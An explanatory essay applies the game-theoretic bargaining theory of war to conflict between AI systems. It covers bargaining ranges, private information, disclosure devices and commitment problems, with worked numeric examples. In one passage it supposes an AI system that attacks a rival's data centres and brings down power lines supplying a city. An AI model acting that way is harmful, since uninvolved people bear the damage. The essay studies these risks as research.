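# The cost of conflict between AI systems, and why bargaining between them can fail

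## What it means for conflict to be costly, and why it is a puzzle

The bargaining theory of conflict is a branch of game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose. It treats wars, strikes, lawsuits and collapsed business deals as failed negotiations. Economists and political scientists developed it with people, firms and states in mind. *War as a Commitment Problem* (Powell, 2006) traces the formal work on war back at least to the economist Thomas Schelling, who observed in 1960 that most "conflict situations are essentially bargaining situations".

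AI safety researchers have since applied the theory to AI systems that negotiate or compete, whether for their owners or for their own goals. Clifton, Martin and DiGiovanni (2022) consider conflict between AI systems in *When does technical work to reduce AGI conflict make a difference?*, and Goldstein considers conflict between AI systems and people in *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*. The theory applies to AI systems because its conclusions depend much more on what the parties want, know and can promise than on what they are made of.

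Fighting uses up resources, so the parties have less to share after a war than before it. They could have divided the larger amount instead and all been better off. Powell calls their failure to do so the inefficiency puzzle of war.

### Efficiency and equilibrium

An outcome is inefficient, or Pareto-inefficient after the economist Vilfredo Pareto, if there is another available outcome that every party would prefer. Otherwise it is efficient. An efficient outcome need not be fair. Giving everything to one party is efficient, because any change would make that party worse off.

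A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one for each party, in which no party gains by changing its own strategy alone. Equilibria can be inefficient. In an example from Goldstein, two sides already at war each choose between limited and total war. Each receives 0.4 if both keep the war limited and 0.1 if both wage total war. If only one side wages total war, it receives 0.3 and the other receives nothing. Limited war on both sides is an equilibrium, because a side that escalates alone drops from 0.4 to 0.3. Total war on both sides is also an equilibrium, even though both would prefer limited war, because a side that shows restraint alone drops from 0.1 to zero.

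Rational agents need not be in equilibrium. In an equilibrium, each party correctly anticipates what the others will do, but a party can be rational and still act on a wrong guess.

### The bargaining range

Suppose two parties, A and B, dispute a prize worth 100, which they can divide in any proportion. If they fight, A wins the whole prize with probability 0.6 and B wins it with probability 0.4. Fighting costs A 10 and B 15, whoever wins. Both know all these numbers.

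On average, war is worth 0.6 × 100 − 10 = 50 to A and 0.4 × 100 − 15 = 25 to B. A should therefore accept any settlement that gives it more than 50. B should accept any settlement that leaves it more than 25, so A can get up to 75. Every split that gives A between 50 and 75 is better than war for both, and these splits make up the bargaining range.

The range is 25 wide, which equals the total cost of fighting. Together, the parties expect to hold 75 after a war and 100 without one, so avoiding war leaves them 25 more to share. At a split of 60 to 40, each party gets a share that matches its chance of winning and saves its own costs. At 51 to 49, nearly all of the saving goes to B, and at 74 to 26, nearly all of it goes to A. Both parties therefore prefer any split inside the range to war, but they disagree about which split it should be.

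*Rationalist Explanations for War* (Fearon, 1995) gives the general form. The prize is worth 1, A's chance of winning is *p*, and the costs of war to A and B are *c*<sub>A</sub> and *c*<sub>B</sub>. War is then worth *p* − *c*<sub>A</sub> to A and 1 − *p* − *c*<sub>B</sub> to B, so the bargaining range for A's share runs from *p* − *c*<sub>A</sub> to *p* + *c*<sub>B</sub>. This range contains some settlements whenever both costs are above zero.

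A change in relative strength moves the range without closing it. If A's chance of winning rises to 0.8, A will accept no less than 70, and the range runs from 70 to 95. It is still 25 wide, because its width is the sum of the two sides' costs. Fearon adds that the costs in the formula are relative to the stakes. If the prize were worth 50, the same losses of 10 and 15 would produce a range covering half of it.

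In most disputes the sides already hold shares of what they are disputing, but this does not change the result. Suppose A holds 40 and B holds 60, and A would rather fight because war is worth 50 to it. Powell shows that if B knows what A wants, it should concede just enough to satisfy A. B then gives up 10 and keeps 50, whereas war would leave it with 25. The whole gain of 25 from avoiding war goes to B, because A gets no more from the bargain than it would have got from fighting. The same reasoning holds however large the necessary concession is. Powell finds this historically implausible, since states sometimes fight precisely because they have learned whom they are facing. He takes such cases as a sign that missing information is not the only cause of war.

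The model is less useful when one side is vastly stronger. Goldstein compares this case to people stepping on ant-hills, where the costs of conflict are too small to make bargaining worthwhile. If A would win a prize worth 100 with probability 0.99, and fighting would cost it 0.5, it will accept no less than 98.5. A bargaining range still exists, but B can get at most 1.5.

### Why the usual explanations do not solve the puzzle

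In the example, war is worth 50 to A and 25 to B, so both expect to gain from it, but both would still prefer a split of 60 to 40. Expected gain is one common explanation of war, but it shows only that war can be better than getting nothing, which Fearon argues is rarely the alternative.

Fearon makes a similar objection to the argument from anarchy, which attributes war to the lack of any authority above states that could prevent it. The lack of a police force explains why A is free to attack, but not why A and B, who are equally free to negotiate, fail to agree on something better for both. According to Fearon, an explanation that assumes rational parties has to identify what kept them from finding or accepting a settlement in the range.

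Leaders may also go to war because they are irrational, or because they enjoy the benefits while soldiers and citizens suffer the harm. Fearon sets both explanations aside without denying their importance. Goldstein likewise assumes broadly rational parties, and describes the result as a worst-case analysis in which war may break out even if both sides play their best strategies.

### Why inefficiency is judged after the event

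Suppose A and B fight, and A wins. A ends with 90 and B with −15. If B had handed over the prize instead, A would have had 100 and B would have had zero. If B wins, B ends with 85 and A with −10, and again both would have done better if A had handed over the prize. Economists call this *ex post* inefficiency, meaning inefficiency judged after the event.

Fearon uses the idea to criticise a distinction that historians often draw between wanted and unwanted wars. A war is wanted if the leaders on both sides thought it a gamble worth taking. Its costs are still wasted, even if the expected benefits exceed them. Both sides knew beforehand that they would bear these costs, so they had a reason to look for a way to avoid them. It is therefore a mistake to infer, as people usually do, that no settlement could have satisfied both sides.

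A conflict can be inefficient even when each side made the best choice given what it knew. Suppose that A is unsure how much B would lose by fighting, and believes with probability 0.9 that B would rather give up 80 than fight. Demanding 80 is then worth 0.9 × 80 + 0.1 × 50 = 77 to A on average, which is more than the 75 at the top of the original range, so A is right to demand it. If B is the party described above, for whom war is worth 25, then B is right to refuse the 20 on offer. They fight, and afterwards both would rather have settled at 60 to 40.

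In *When would AGIs engage in conflict?*, the second post in their series, Clifton and colleagues define costly conflict as inefficiency, meaning that all the agents involved prefer some other outcome to the one that occurred. They acknowledge that this definition is broad. It is not limited to especially bad conflicts, and it also covers agents who avoid a catastrophe by settling on somewhat wasteful terms.

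### What the argument assumes

The bargaining range depends on several assumptions, and each of them opens a route to conflict if it fails.

The prize must be *divisible*, but it may be impossible to split a throne or a holy site 60 to 40. Fearon considers truly indivisible disputes rare, because the parties can usually pay compensation, link the dispute to other matters, take turns or draw lots. He notes that Mafia families have apparently used lotteries to allocate construction contracts and so avoided wars among themselves. Powell goes further and argues that indivisibility never removes the puzzle. A lottery that awards the prize to A with probability 0.6 is worth 60 to A and 40 to B, which is better for both than war. However, there may be no assurance that the loser will respect the draw.

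The calculation also assumes *risk neutrality*, meaning that each party values a gamble at its average result. Cautious parties have a wider range of splits that both prefer to war. Suppose each party values a share *x* at 10√*x*, so that the whole prize still counts as 100, and the costs are on the same scale. War is still worth 50 to A and 25 to B, but A now prefers any share above 25 to war and B prefers any share above 6.25, so both prefer a split that gives A between 25 and 93.75. If the parties like to gamble, the range shrinks and can disappear. For example, if each values a share at *x*²/100, A needs about 71 and B needs 50, so no split can satisfy both. Both would still prefer Powell's lottery to war, since it offers the same gamble without the costs, so the difficulty is again whether they will keep to the result.

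A third assumption is *shared beliefs* about who would win. If A puts its own chance at 0.8 while B puts its own at 0.6, A holds out for 70 and B for 45, and the two demands come to 115. Because fighting is costly, the two sides can be somewhat overoptimistic and still have room to settle. In this example the range disappears only when their estimates add up to more than 1.25. Fearon observes that rational parties should know that there is only one true probability, and therefore that acceptable settlements exist even when they cannot tell which ones they are. It remains to explain what prevents them from comparing what they know.

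The terms must also be *enforceable*. A split of 60 to 40 is worth 40 to B only if A will not demand more later.

Finally, the calculation leaves out the cost of keeping the peace. Powell points out that a settlement may require both sides to stay armed indefinitely, and Slantchev's lecture notes *The Causes of War* (2005) list such costs among four mechanisms that lead rational parties to fight. If guarding the settlement would cost A and B more than 25 between them, they would have less to share in peace than they expect to hold after a war, and the range of settlements that both prefer to war would disappear.

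### Costly to whom?

All the costs discussed so far are defined by the parties' own preferences. When the parties are AI systems, those costs can differ from the costs to humans.

Whether a conflict is costly to the AI systems involved is a separate question from whether it harms people. Two AI programs playing a simulated war game for points might wreck each other's simulated cities and both finish with fewer points than a truce would have given them. That conflict is costly to the agents, but no human loses anything important. In a different case, an AI system whose only goal is to make a rival system fail at whatever it wants attacks the rival's data centres and brings down power lines that also supply a city. Any settlement the rival would prefer to the conflict is worse for the attacker, so no outcome is better for both. By the definition above, the attack is not inefficient for the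 agents, although it may be disastrous for the people in the city.

In many ordinary cases the two kinds of cost occur together. *Agentic Copyright, Data Scraping & AI Governance* (2026) describes a hypothetical deadlock in which a dozen AI agents request a licence for the same content at the same time. The creator's agent takes this as evidence of high demand and raises the price, and the other agents refuse the deal. The agents miss their objectives, and the people they represent lose a deal that would have suited them. Although this is not a war, it is a similar kind of failure. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) attributes both failed trades between a buyer and a seller and avoidable conflicts between parties unsure of each other's strength to the same trade-off between asking for more and risking refusal.

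Clifton and colleagues build their analysis on this distinction. They argue that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with broadly human abilities or better, might not avoid conflict that is costly by its own preferences, however capable it is. They also argue that conflict that is costly to humans might not be costly to the AGI systems.

The bargaining range gives one reason to doubt the first claim, since sufficiently intelligent agents ought to find a way to save the 25 units. Clifton and colleagues agree that AI systems may become much better than people at proving what they know and at binding themselves to agreements, for instance by letting a counterpart inspect copies of them. But they reply that AI systems may be able to start a destructive conflict before they have these skills, that competition may leave no time to use them, and that some facts about a complex agent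 may take too many resources to verify. They also argue that no amount of skill at making promises removes the danger that agents will make incompatible ones.

They are more cautious about the second claim in its pure form, and consider it unlikely on its face that conflict would be literally costless to an agent. They think milder preferences of the same kind matter more, because these shrink the bargaining range without eliminating it, which makes every other cause of conflict more dangerous. The two claims call for different remedies. Better means of negotiating can help agents that want to avoid conflict, but they don't give an agent that doesn't mind conflict a reason to avoid it.

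### The causes of conflict

The following table lists the causes that Clifton and colleagues identify, in slightly simplified wording.

| Type of conflict | Cause |
|---|---|
| Costly, and possible in equilibrium | Private information that agents cannot or will not disclose |
| | Inability to commit to a settlement |
| | An indivisible prize and no means of drawing lots |
| | Playing an inefficient equilibrium although an efficient one exists |
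| Costly, and outside equilibrium | Miscoordination, including incompatible commitments |
| | Fear that other agents will punish cooperation |
| Not costly for at least one agent | Pure spite |
| | Unforgivingness |

They believe that the entries for costly conflict cover every way in which rational agents can reach an inefficient outcome, and they give an informal argument for this. Suppose that agents have no private information, can make promises that depend on one another's promises, and can draw lots together. Kalai and colleagues proved in a 2010 paper that these agents can reach, in equilibrium, any efficient outcome that gives each of them more than it could secure alone. So if agents without private information have only inefficient equilibria, they must lack at least one of these two abilities. Private information is another reason efficient equilibria may not exist. If an efficient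 equilibrium does exist and the outcome is still inefficient, the agents either settled on a worse equilibrium or misjudged one another and were not in equilibrium.

Including miscoordination is the main departure from Fearon. Clifton and colleagues read him as assuming that parties will play an efficient equilibrium if there is one. Powell also doubts explanations of this kind. He considers them at best a weak answer to the puzzle without a convincing theory of why parties would select an equilibrium that is worse for all of them. His objection applies to the fourth entry in the table, which Clifton and colleagues think unlikely. It has less force against incompatible commitments, where the parties hold mistaken expectations and have not selected an equilibrium together.

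The table also doesn't show how often any of these causes leads to a fight. Gartzke (1999), in *War Is in the Error Term*, argues that Fearon's conditions are necessary but not sufficient for war, and that explaining why a particular war broke out is like explaining why a tossed coin came up heads. Fearon concedes that private information and the lack of an enforcing authority are constant features of international politics, so neither alone can explain why one dispute ends in war and another in a settlement. His answer is to build a specific model of each mechanism and see how the risk of war changes with factors such as the size of a shift in power or the cost of fighting relative to the stakes.

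## Conflict caused by private information

Rational parties can fight even when both know that some settlement would be better for them than war, because one may not know which settlements the other would accept. A party's private information is what it knows about its own strength, costs or preferences that the other party does not. The simplest model of how private information leads to war has one uncertain fact and one offer.

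### A safe offer or a risky one

As in the earlier example, A and B dispute a prize worth 100, and fighting costs A 10 and B 15, but now B may be weak or strong. A beats a weak B with probability 0.6, so war is worth 50 to A and 25 to B. A beats a strong B with probability 0.3, so war is worth 20 to A and 55 to B. B knows its own strength, but A knows only that B is weak with probability 0.6 and strong with probability 0.4. A makes one final offer, and if B refuses it, they fight. B accepts an offer equal to what it expects from war.

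A has two offers worth considering.

| A offers B | A gets if B is weak | A gets if B is strong | A's average | Chance of war |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 55 | 45 | 45 | 45 | 0 |
| 25 | 75 | 20, after a war | 53 | 0.4 |

An offer between 25 and 55 gives a weak B more than it needs and still fails to satisfy a strong one. An offer below 25 leads to war with either type, and A then gets only 38 on average. A therefore offers 25 and risks war with a strong B. War has a probability of 0.4 and destroys 25, so the expected loss is 10.

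Whether B is weak or strong, there are settlements that both sides prefer to war. If B is weak, these are the splits that give A between 50 and 75, and if B is strong, those that give A between 20 and 45. The ranges do not overlap, so A has to guess B's strength. If A gambles that B is weak, a strong B is no worse off, because it gets 55 whether it fights or accepts the safe offer. A weak B gets 25 instead of 55. A gains 8 on average, so it gambles even though the two sides together lose an average of 10.

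The gamble pays only if B is likely enough to be weak. If *w* is the probability of weakness, the risky offer is worth 75*w* + 20(1 − *w*) to A, which exceeds 45 when *w* is above 5/11, or about 0.45. Slantchev and Tarar, in *Mutual Optimism as a Rationalist Explanation of War*, give the general rule. Let *p*<sub>S</sub> and *p*<sub>W</sub> be the chances that a strong and a weak B would win, and let *c* be the total cost of war as a share of the prize. A makes the risky offer when it puts the probability of a strong B below

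(*p*<sub>S</sub> − *p*<sub>W</sub>) / (*p*<sub>S</sub> − *p*<sub>W</sub> + *c*).

In the example this is 0.3/0.55, or 6/11, which is the same threshold seen from the other side.

Historians often say that wars begin when both sides are too hopeful. Slantchev and Tarar use the model to define this optimism precisely, without assuming that either side is irrational. A is optimistic when its belief that B is weak is above the threshold, and B is optimistic when it is strong. War occurs if and only if both are optimistic. If A is pessimistic, it concedes 55 to avoid war, and if B is weak, it accepts whatever A offers.

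Mark Fey and Kristopher Ramsay objected in 2007 that war occurs in models of this kind only because the models treat A's offer as final. Once B refuses 25, A knows that B is strong, and A would rather concede 55 than fight. If the two sides could still communicate, A would surely make that higher offer.

Slantchev and Tarar reply that A learns this much from a refusal only when B can be one of two types. In a case based on their figures, fighting costs each side 10, and B's chance of winning is equally likely to be 0.25, 0.5 or 0.75. B then needs 15, 40 or 65 to stay at peace. A does best by offering 15, which is worth about 47 to it on average, compared with 45 for an offer of 40 and 35 for 65. If B refuses, A learns only that B is not the weakest type. If A could then make one last offer, it would choose 40, worth 37.5, over 65, worth 35, and would still risk war.

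They also argue that a hotline that always worked would make B's threat empty. If A could reopen talks whenever B decided to fight, B could never attack without A's consent, and A would have no reason to concede anything. In their model of this case, every equilibrium is peaceful, and B never gets more than it already holds, even if it would do better by fighting. B therefore has bargaining power only if there is some point of no return. They concede that the gamble is not inevitable, because when neither side has all the power to make offers, other equilibria may exist in which no one takes the risk.

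### Whether a better procedure would help

If the rule that A makes a final offer causes the loss, the parties might look for a better rule. Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved in 1983 that in a large class of cases they will not find one that removes the loss altogether. Their theorem concerns a seller who owns an object and a buyer who may want it, under these conditions:

- Each knows only its own value for the object, and the two values are statistically independent.
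- Each value can fall anywhere in a continuous range, and the two ranges overlap, so a trade may or may not be worthwhile.
- Both parties are risk neutral and can pay in money.
- Neither will take part if it expects to end up worse off than without a trade.
- No outsider adds money.

Under these conditions, no bargaining procedure has an equilibrium in which the parties trade exactly when the buyer values the object more than the seller does.

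The reason is that getting both parties to be honest takes more money than their trades create. Suppose the buyer's and seller's values are each spread evenly between 0 and 1. If every worthwhile trade took place, the average gain per meeting would be 1/6, counting the meetings in which there is nothing to gain. A buyer will understate its value if doing so lowers the price it pays. Charging the buyer exactly the seller's value prevents this, but gives the buyer the whole gain. Likewise, a seller will be honest if it receives exactly the buyer's value, which gives the seller the whole gain. No other way of inducing honesty in every worthwhile trade costs less on average. The two parties would therefore need an average of 2/6 between them, but their trades create only 1/6, and nobody is there to supply the difference.

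In the best equilibrium that any procedure can achieve for these values, the parties trade only when the buyer's value exceeds the seller's by at least 1/4. They realise 27/32 of the possible gains, or about 84 percent. One simple procedure that achieves this has each side write down a price, and they trade at the midpoint if the buyer's price is at least as high as the seller's. In that equilibrium, the seller asks for two thirds of its value plus 1/4, and the buyer offers two thirds of its value plus 1/12. A seller with a value of 0.4 asks for about 0.52 and a buyer with a value of 0.6 offers about 0.48, so they don't trade, even though a trade would have gained them 0.2 in total. Of all the worthwhile trades, 7 in 16 fail in this way, but only about 16 percent of the possible gains are lost because the trades that fail are the least valuable ones.

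The theorem does not carry over directly to war, because peace always saves the costs of fighting, whereas a trade is sometimes not worth making. Fey and Ramsay, in *Uncertainty and Incentives in Crisis Bargaining*, apply the same method to war, allowing for this difference. They also assume that either side can reject a settlement at any stage, even after seeing the terms, because no court can hold states to a contract. Their main tool is the revelation principle, under which any equilibrium of any procedure can be matched by an equivalent procedure in which each party reports its private information and has no reason to lie. If no such procedure can guarantee peace, no procedure can, even one with many rounds of offers, threats or mediation.

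Fey and Ramsay find that the effect of private information depends on what the parties are unsure about. Uncertainty about costs is relatively harmless. Suppose both sides know that A would win with probability 0.6, but A does not know whether war would cost B 5 or 30. In either case, both sides would do better with a 60 to 40 split than with war, so a procedure that always imposed this split would keep the peace. But if A could make a final offer, it might still prefer to demand more and risk war.

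Uncertainty about strength is more serious. A peaceful settlement is worth the same to B whether B is weak or strong, so if a strong B received a larger share on its word alone, a weak B would claim to be strong. A procedure that never leads to war must therefore give both the same share. In the original example, a strong B needs at least 55, and A, which expects 38 from war on average, would give up as much as 62. A rule that always gave B 58 would keep the peace. If war cost each side only 5, however, a strong B would need 65 and A would concede no more than 57. No fixed share would satisfy both, so every procedure would carry some risk of war. Fey and Ramsay prove a similar general result for cases where both parties are unsure of their relative strength and the costs of war are low. An outside subsidy, for instance from a third country or an international organisation, can close the gap,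 and would have to be at least 8 in the low-cost example.

### Delay as a form of loss

When nothing forces a final decision, private information can cause delay instead of breakdown. Suppose a seller has no use for an object, and a buyer values it at either 100 or 40 with equal probability. The seller can name one price today and, if the buyer refuses, another next month. Waiting a month halves the value of any deal to both sides.

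The seller does best to ask 70 today and 40 next month. A buyer with a value of 100 gains 30 by paying 70 now. Buying at 40 next month would gain it 60, but the delay halves that to 30, so it has no reason to wait. A buyer with a value of 40 refuses the first offer and buys a month later. The seller earns 45 on average, 35 from early sales and 10 from late ones, compared with 40 if it asked 40 at once. With probability 0.5 the deal comes late and the delay destroys half of its value of 40, so the expected loss is 10.

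The parties cannot agree to skip the wait, because the buyer's willingness to wait shows that its value is low. A buyer with a high value loses more by waiting. If the seller cut its price a minute after a refusal, every buyer would refuse the first price. A single final offer would be more wasteful in this example. The seller would ask 100 and lose the sale half the time, at an expected cost of 20. Keeping the talks open halves that cost but reduces the seller's income from 50 to 45.

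Economists have explained some strikes this way. A firm that says it cannot afford higher wages makes the claim more believable by enduring a strike that a more profitable firm would raise wages to end. In disputes between states, Slantchev and Tarar point to threats and military moves that a state uses to try to show an opponent it has been underestimated. These actions are informative because they are dangerous, and they sometimes cause the war they were meant to prevent.

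### Why the parties do not simply reveal the facts

In the original example, the whole loss occurs because A doesn't know whether B is strong. B knows, but A cannot take B's word for it. A weak B gets 25 if A knows the truth and 55 if A believes it is strong, so a weak B would also claim to be strong. Fearon calls this an incentive to misrepresent. To be believed, B needs proof, such as an inspection of its forces or, if B is a computer program, of its code.

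In 1981, Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each published a well-known argument that private information will all be revealed if it can be proved. Suppose ten sellers have goods worth 1, 2 and so on up to 10, and each can show a certificate of its goods' true quality or stay silent. If all of them stayed silent, buyers would pay the average of 5.5, so the sellers with goods worth 6 or more would do better to show their certificates. The remaining goods are worth 3 on average, so the sellers of goods worth 4 and 5 show their certificates too. This continues until only the seller with the worst goods has nothing to gain by disclosing, and buyers correctly infer that a silent seller has the worst goods. Economists call this process *unraveling*.

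*From Design to Disclosure* (Ali, Kleiner and Zhang, 2024) points out that the argument assumes that in any group of silent parties, at least one must strictly gain by proving that it differs from the others. This assumption fails when the party that receives the proof makes a take-it-or-leave-it offer. For example, a buyer who proves that it values an object at 80 will face a price of 80 and gain nothing.

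A strong B gains nothing by proving its strength, because A then offers it exactly 55, which is what it would have got by fighting. The proof averts a fight and so saves 25, all of which A keeps. Since B is indifferent, it might disclose anyway and bring about peace, but it would stay silent if disclosing reduced its payoff at all. DiGiovanni and Clifton (2022), in *Commitment games with conditional information revelation*, describe a strong country in this position as preferring to disclose. Under the final-offer rule its payoff is the same either way, so the preference would have to come from some further benefit.

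B would have a reason to prove its strength if it could sometimes make the final offer. A would then accept as little as 20 if it had proof that B was strong, but would hold out for 38 if it kept its original beliefs, so proof would be worth up to 18 to a strong B. The same change does not help in an ordinary sale. Ali and colleagues observe that when the buyer makes the offer, the buyer's value does not affect what the seller will accept, so proving that value still earns the buyer nothing.

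Ali and colleagues find that many outcomes are possible when full disclosure never strictly benefits the party making it. Under some further conditions, including that there are many possible types and each is unlikely, equilibria range from full disclosure to complete silence, with many kinds of partial disclosure in between. The result does not cover a B with only two types, but it shows that being able to prove the facts is a weak reason to expect them to come out.

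Economists have found other obstacles. A may not know whether B has any proof to show, so A can't treat B's silence as an admission. B may have to spend resources to produce the proof, or A may be too naive to draw the right conclusion from B's silence.

A more serious obstacle is that the proof can reveal too much. *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure* (DiGiovanni and Clifton, 2023) adds a weak point to Slantchev and Tarar's model. B's weak point is in one of two places, which A thinks equally likely, and A can attack one of them whether or not there is a war. Suppose that if A strikes the right place, it gains 5 and B loses 12, but if it strikes the wrong place, it loses 8. A will not strike if it has to guess, because it would lose 1.5 on average. But an inspector who counts B's troops will also see the weak point. If a strong B allowed the inspection, it would get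 a settlement of 55 and then lose 12 to the attack, leaving it with 43. It does better by refusing the inspection and fighting. A weak B also does not want to be inspected, so A learns nothing from a refusal and makes the risky offer as before.

B cannot prove its strength without also revealing its weak point. If it could, the situation would be the same as if it had no weak point. DiGiovanni and Clifton expect that AI systems may often be unable to disclose one such fact without the other. An agent might have to share its source code, or all the parameters of a neural network that lacks cleanly separate modules, and its counterpart could search these for vulnerabilities. Firms face a similar problem when the evidence that would reassure a partner also contains a trade secret.

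Even being able to choose exactly which facts to prove does not always prevent conflict. The 2022 workshop paper gives an example in which a village's warriors are camped somewhere on a mountain, and the higher they are, the stronger they are. In a fight, the attacker will drop paratroopers as close to the camp as it can, and the villagers want them to land high up, far from their homes. A village whose warriors are camped low would rather let the attacker guess, since the guess will probably be too high. In the equilibrium that DiGiovanni and Clifton construct, only villages with a strength above about 0.38, on a scale from 0 to 1, disclose it. The attacker demands everything from the villages that don't disclose their strength, and those villages fight.

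### Disclosure on conditions

A strong B would have no reason to fear the inspection if A had already committed not to exploit what it learned. DiGiovanni and Clifton study what agents could achieve if they could make disclosure depend on such commitments. Their scheme has four steps in this example.

1. After B learns its own strength, each party submits a *device*. This is a binding rule that determines what the party will do and whether it will disclose its private information, depending on which device the other party has submitted.
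2. The devices contain a *target action* for each possible state of the facts. Here, A and B divide the prize according to their chances of winning a war, and A leaves the weak point alone. A weak B gets 40 and a strong B gets 70.
3. If both parties have submitted the right devices, B's device discloses its strength and its weak point, and both parties carry out the target action.
4. If A has submitted a different device, B's device discloses nothing and refuses every offer. A must then fight without knowing B's strength or where its weak point is.

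Submitting the right device is worth 0.6 × 60 + 0.4 × 30 = 48 to A on average, and deviating is worth 38. B also gains, since it gets 40 if weak and 70 if strong, compared with 25 and 55 from war. A weak B would like to pass itself off as strong and get 70, but it cannot, because the target action depends on what the inspection finds. Françoise Forges studied devices of this kind in 2013 without verifiable disclosure. In her setting, the split by odds is impossible because a weak B could pass itself off as strong.

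B's device must be able to punish A without disclosing B's private information to A. If the device disclosed that information before punishing, A could submit a deviant device, learn where B's weak point was and attack it. With more than two parties, those that have submitted the right devices share their information with one another to coordinate the punishment, but withhold that information from the deviator.

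DiGiovanni and Clifton prove a *folk theorem* for these games, meaning a theorem that describes everything that can happen in equilibrium. An outcome is possible in equilibrium if and only if it meets two requirements. It must be feasible, which means that some joint plan of action produces it, possibly with the help of a shared random signal. It must also give every party, whatever its private information, at least as much as it could secure while the others punished it and told it nothing. In symbols, a party *j* with private information *t*<sub>j</sub> must receive at least

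max E[*u*<sub>j</sub>(*a*<sub>j</sub>, *τ*) | *t*<sub>j</sub>],

where *u*<sub>j</sub> is its payoff, *τ* is the punishment by the others, and the maximum is taken over its own actions *a*<sub>j</sub>. The proof follows the example. A party that deviates gets at most this amount and already gets at least as much by conforming, so it has no reason to deviate. It follows that every efficient outcome that leaves each party above this floor is an equilibrium. For agents with these abilities, private information never makes conflict unavoidable.

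The parties must be able to verify one another's private information and know that the device they are shown is the one that will act. Both requirements are demanding. DiGiovanni and Clifton note that they can conflict for a program, since sharing the code that proves a commitment may immediately reveal the private information. They suggest keeping the code for an agent's strategy separate from its private information. Alternatively, each agent could place a copy of itself in a sealed environment, where the copies would read each other in full and report only what the devices allow. The environment would delete its contents if a copy tried to send out anything else. Neither remedy would help much if independently trained agents could not interpret each other's commitments, and DiGiovanni and Clifton think it is unclear whether agents could do this unless their developers deliberately coordinated.

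The theorem also assumes a common prior, meaning that the parties begin with the same probabilities for all the unknown facts and agree on what those facts imply. After disclosure, A knows the facts about B's army but may still disagree with B about what that army can do. If A inspected a strong B and still thought its own chance of winning was 0.6, their minimum demands would add up to 105, even though nothing remained hidden.

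Finally, the devices must be binding. A must leave the weak point alone after seeing it, even though an attack would gain A 5. If A submits the wrong device, B must carry out its punishment, even if B is weak and A offers it far more than it would get from war. A device that checks for an exact match is also brittle, because it punishes a counterpart that uses a different device to do the same thing. DiGiovanni and Clifton therefore add a version for programs that check one another's behaviour, though this version is slightly exploitable. They present the theorem as an ideal standard and acknowledge that neither human institutions nor the AI systems of the time had the transparency and ability to commit that it requires.

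Clifton infers from the theorem that agents who fail to disclose on conditions must be unable to do so. This goes further than the theorem, which shows that efficient equilibria exist but not that agents will choose one. The risky offer also satisfies both requirements, so it is still an equilibrium for A to offer 25, with war following with probability 0.4, when both sides have devices. This gives A 53 on average, more than the 48 it gets from the split by odds, so an A that can count on making the final offer has a reason to reject that split.

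A would do even better with devices that gave B only what it would get from war, 25 if it is weak and 55 if it is strong. This arrangement is also efficient, and A gets 63 from it on average. B prefers to divide the prize in proportion to each side's chance of winning. If each submits a device for the arrangement it prefers, each device treats the other as a deviation, so B discloses nothing and they go to war.

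## Conflict caused by promises that cannot be enforced

The devices described above prevent war only because they are binding. If nothing enforces the parties' promises, they can know everything about each other and still fight.

The simplest case is the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which two players, A and B, each choose once, at the same time, whether to cooperate or defect. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) uses the following payoffs, with A's listed first.

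| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| A cooperates | 2, 2 | −1, 3 |
| A defects | 3, −1 | 0, 0 |

If B cooperates, A gets 3 by defecting and 2 by cooperating. If B defects, A gets 0 by defecting and −1 by cooperating. Defecting is therefore better for A whatever B does, and the same is true for B. Both defect and get 0, although each would have got 2 if both had cooperated.

Talking beforehand does not help, because each player would promise to cooperate and then gain by breaking the promise. A contract with a fine of more than 1 for defecting would solve the problem only if someone could collect the fine. Players who expect to meet many times can sometimes cooperate without a contract, because a player who defects may lose the other's future cooperation. This does not work if a war eliminates one side, because there is no later round in which to retaliate.

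### When one side is growing stronger

Promises are especially hard to enforce when the balance of power is about to change. Suppose A and B have 100 to divide today and another 100 to divide tomorrow. The winner of a war takes everything from then on, so a war today would settle both divisions. A would win today with probability 0.8, but B is growing stronger, so A would win tomorrow with probability only 0.1. War costs A 10 and B 15 on either day, and both sides know all these numbers.

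War today is worth 0.8 × 200 − 10 = 150 to A and 0.2 × 200 − 15 = 25 to B. If they keep the peace, B can give A at most the whole 100 today. Tomorrow B could expect 0.9 × 100 − 15 = 75 from fighting, so it will accept no less, and A can get at most 25. Peace is therefore worth at most 125 to A, which is less than the 150 it expects from war, so A attacks today.

A and B would both prefer a binding agreement to war if it gave A between 150 and 175 of the total. Splitting the prize 80 to 20 on both days, for example, would give A 160 and B 40. But B cannot credibly promise to keep such an agreement, because tomorrow it will be strong enough to insist on 75. A therefore attacks today, before B becomes stronger.

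The size of the shift matters. By waiting, A gives up 70 of what it could expect to win of tomorrow's prize, since its chance falls from 0.8 to 0.1. To make up for this, B can give A the 20 that matches B's own chance of winning today, along with the whole 25 that peace saves. That comes to only 45. More generally, let each day's prize be worth 1, let *p* and *p*′ be A's chances of winning today and tomorrow, and let *c* be the total cost of war. B cannot buy peace if

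*p* − *p*′ > (1 − *p*) + *c*.

In the example, 0.7 is greater than 0.45. If A's chance fell only to 0.35, B could just manage to keep the peace.

The speed of the shift also matters, because a slower shift can let B hand over most of A's share while A is still strong enough to insist on it. Suppose the same 200 arrives in four instalments of 50, and A's chance of winning falls from 0.8 to 0.6, then to 0.4 and then to 0.1. B can hand over the first two instalments in full, then 35 of the third and 20 of the fourth. A receives 155, which is more than the 150 it expects from war, and neither side would do better by fighting at any stage.

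Powell turned to commitment problems partly because private information does not explain long wars well. Fearon observed that after a few years of civil war, both sides usually have a good idea of each other's strength and resolve. Yet of the 123 civil wars that began between 1945 and 1999, 70 lasted at least five years and 39 at least ten.

Powell uses Britain in the 1930s as an example of a state that fought after learning whom it was facing. Britain made larger and larger concessions while it was unsure what would satisfy Hitler, and went to war after it became more confident that nothing it was willing to concede would be enough. A few days before the war, the foreign secretary, Lord Halifax, wrote that he saw no way of accommodating Hitler if Hitler really wanted to annex land in the east. Powell accepts that uncertainty played a large part in these events, and they do not prove that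 a shift in power caused the war.

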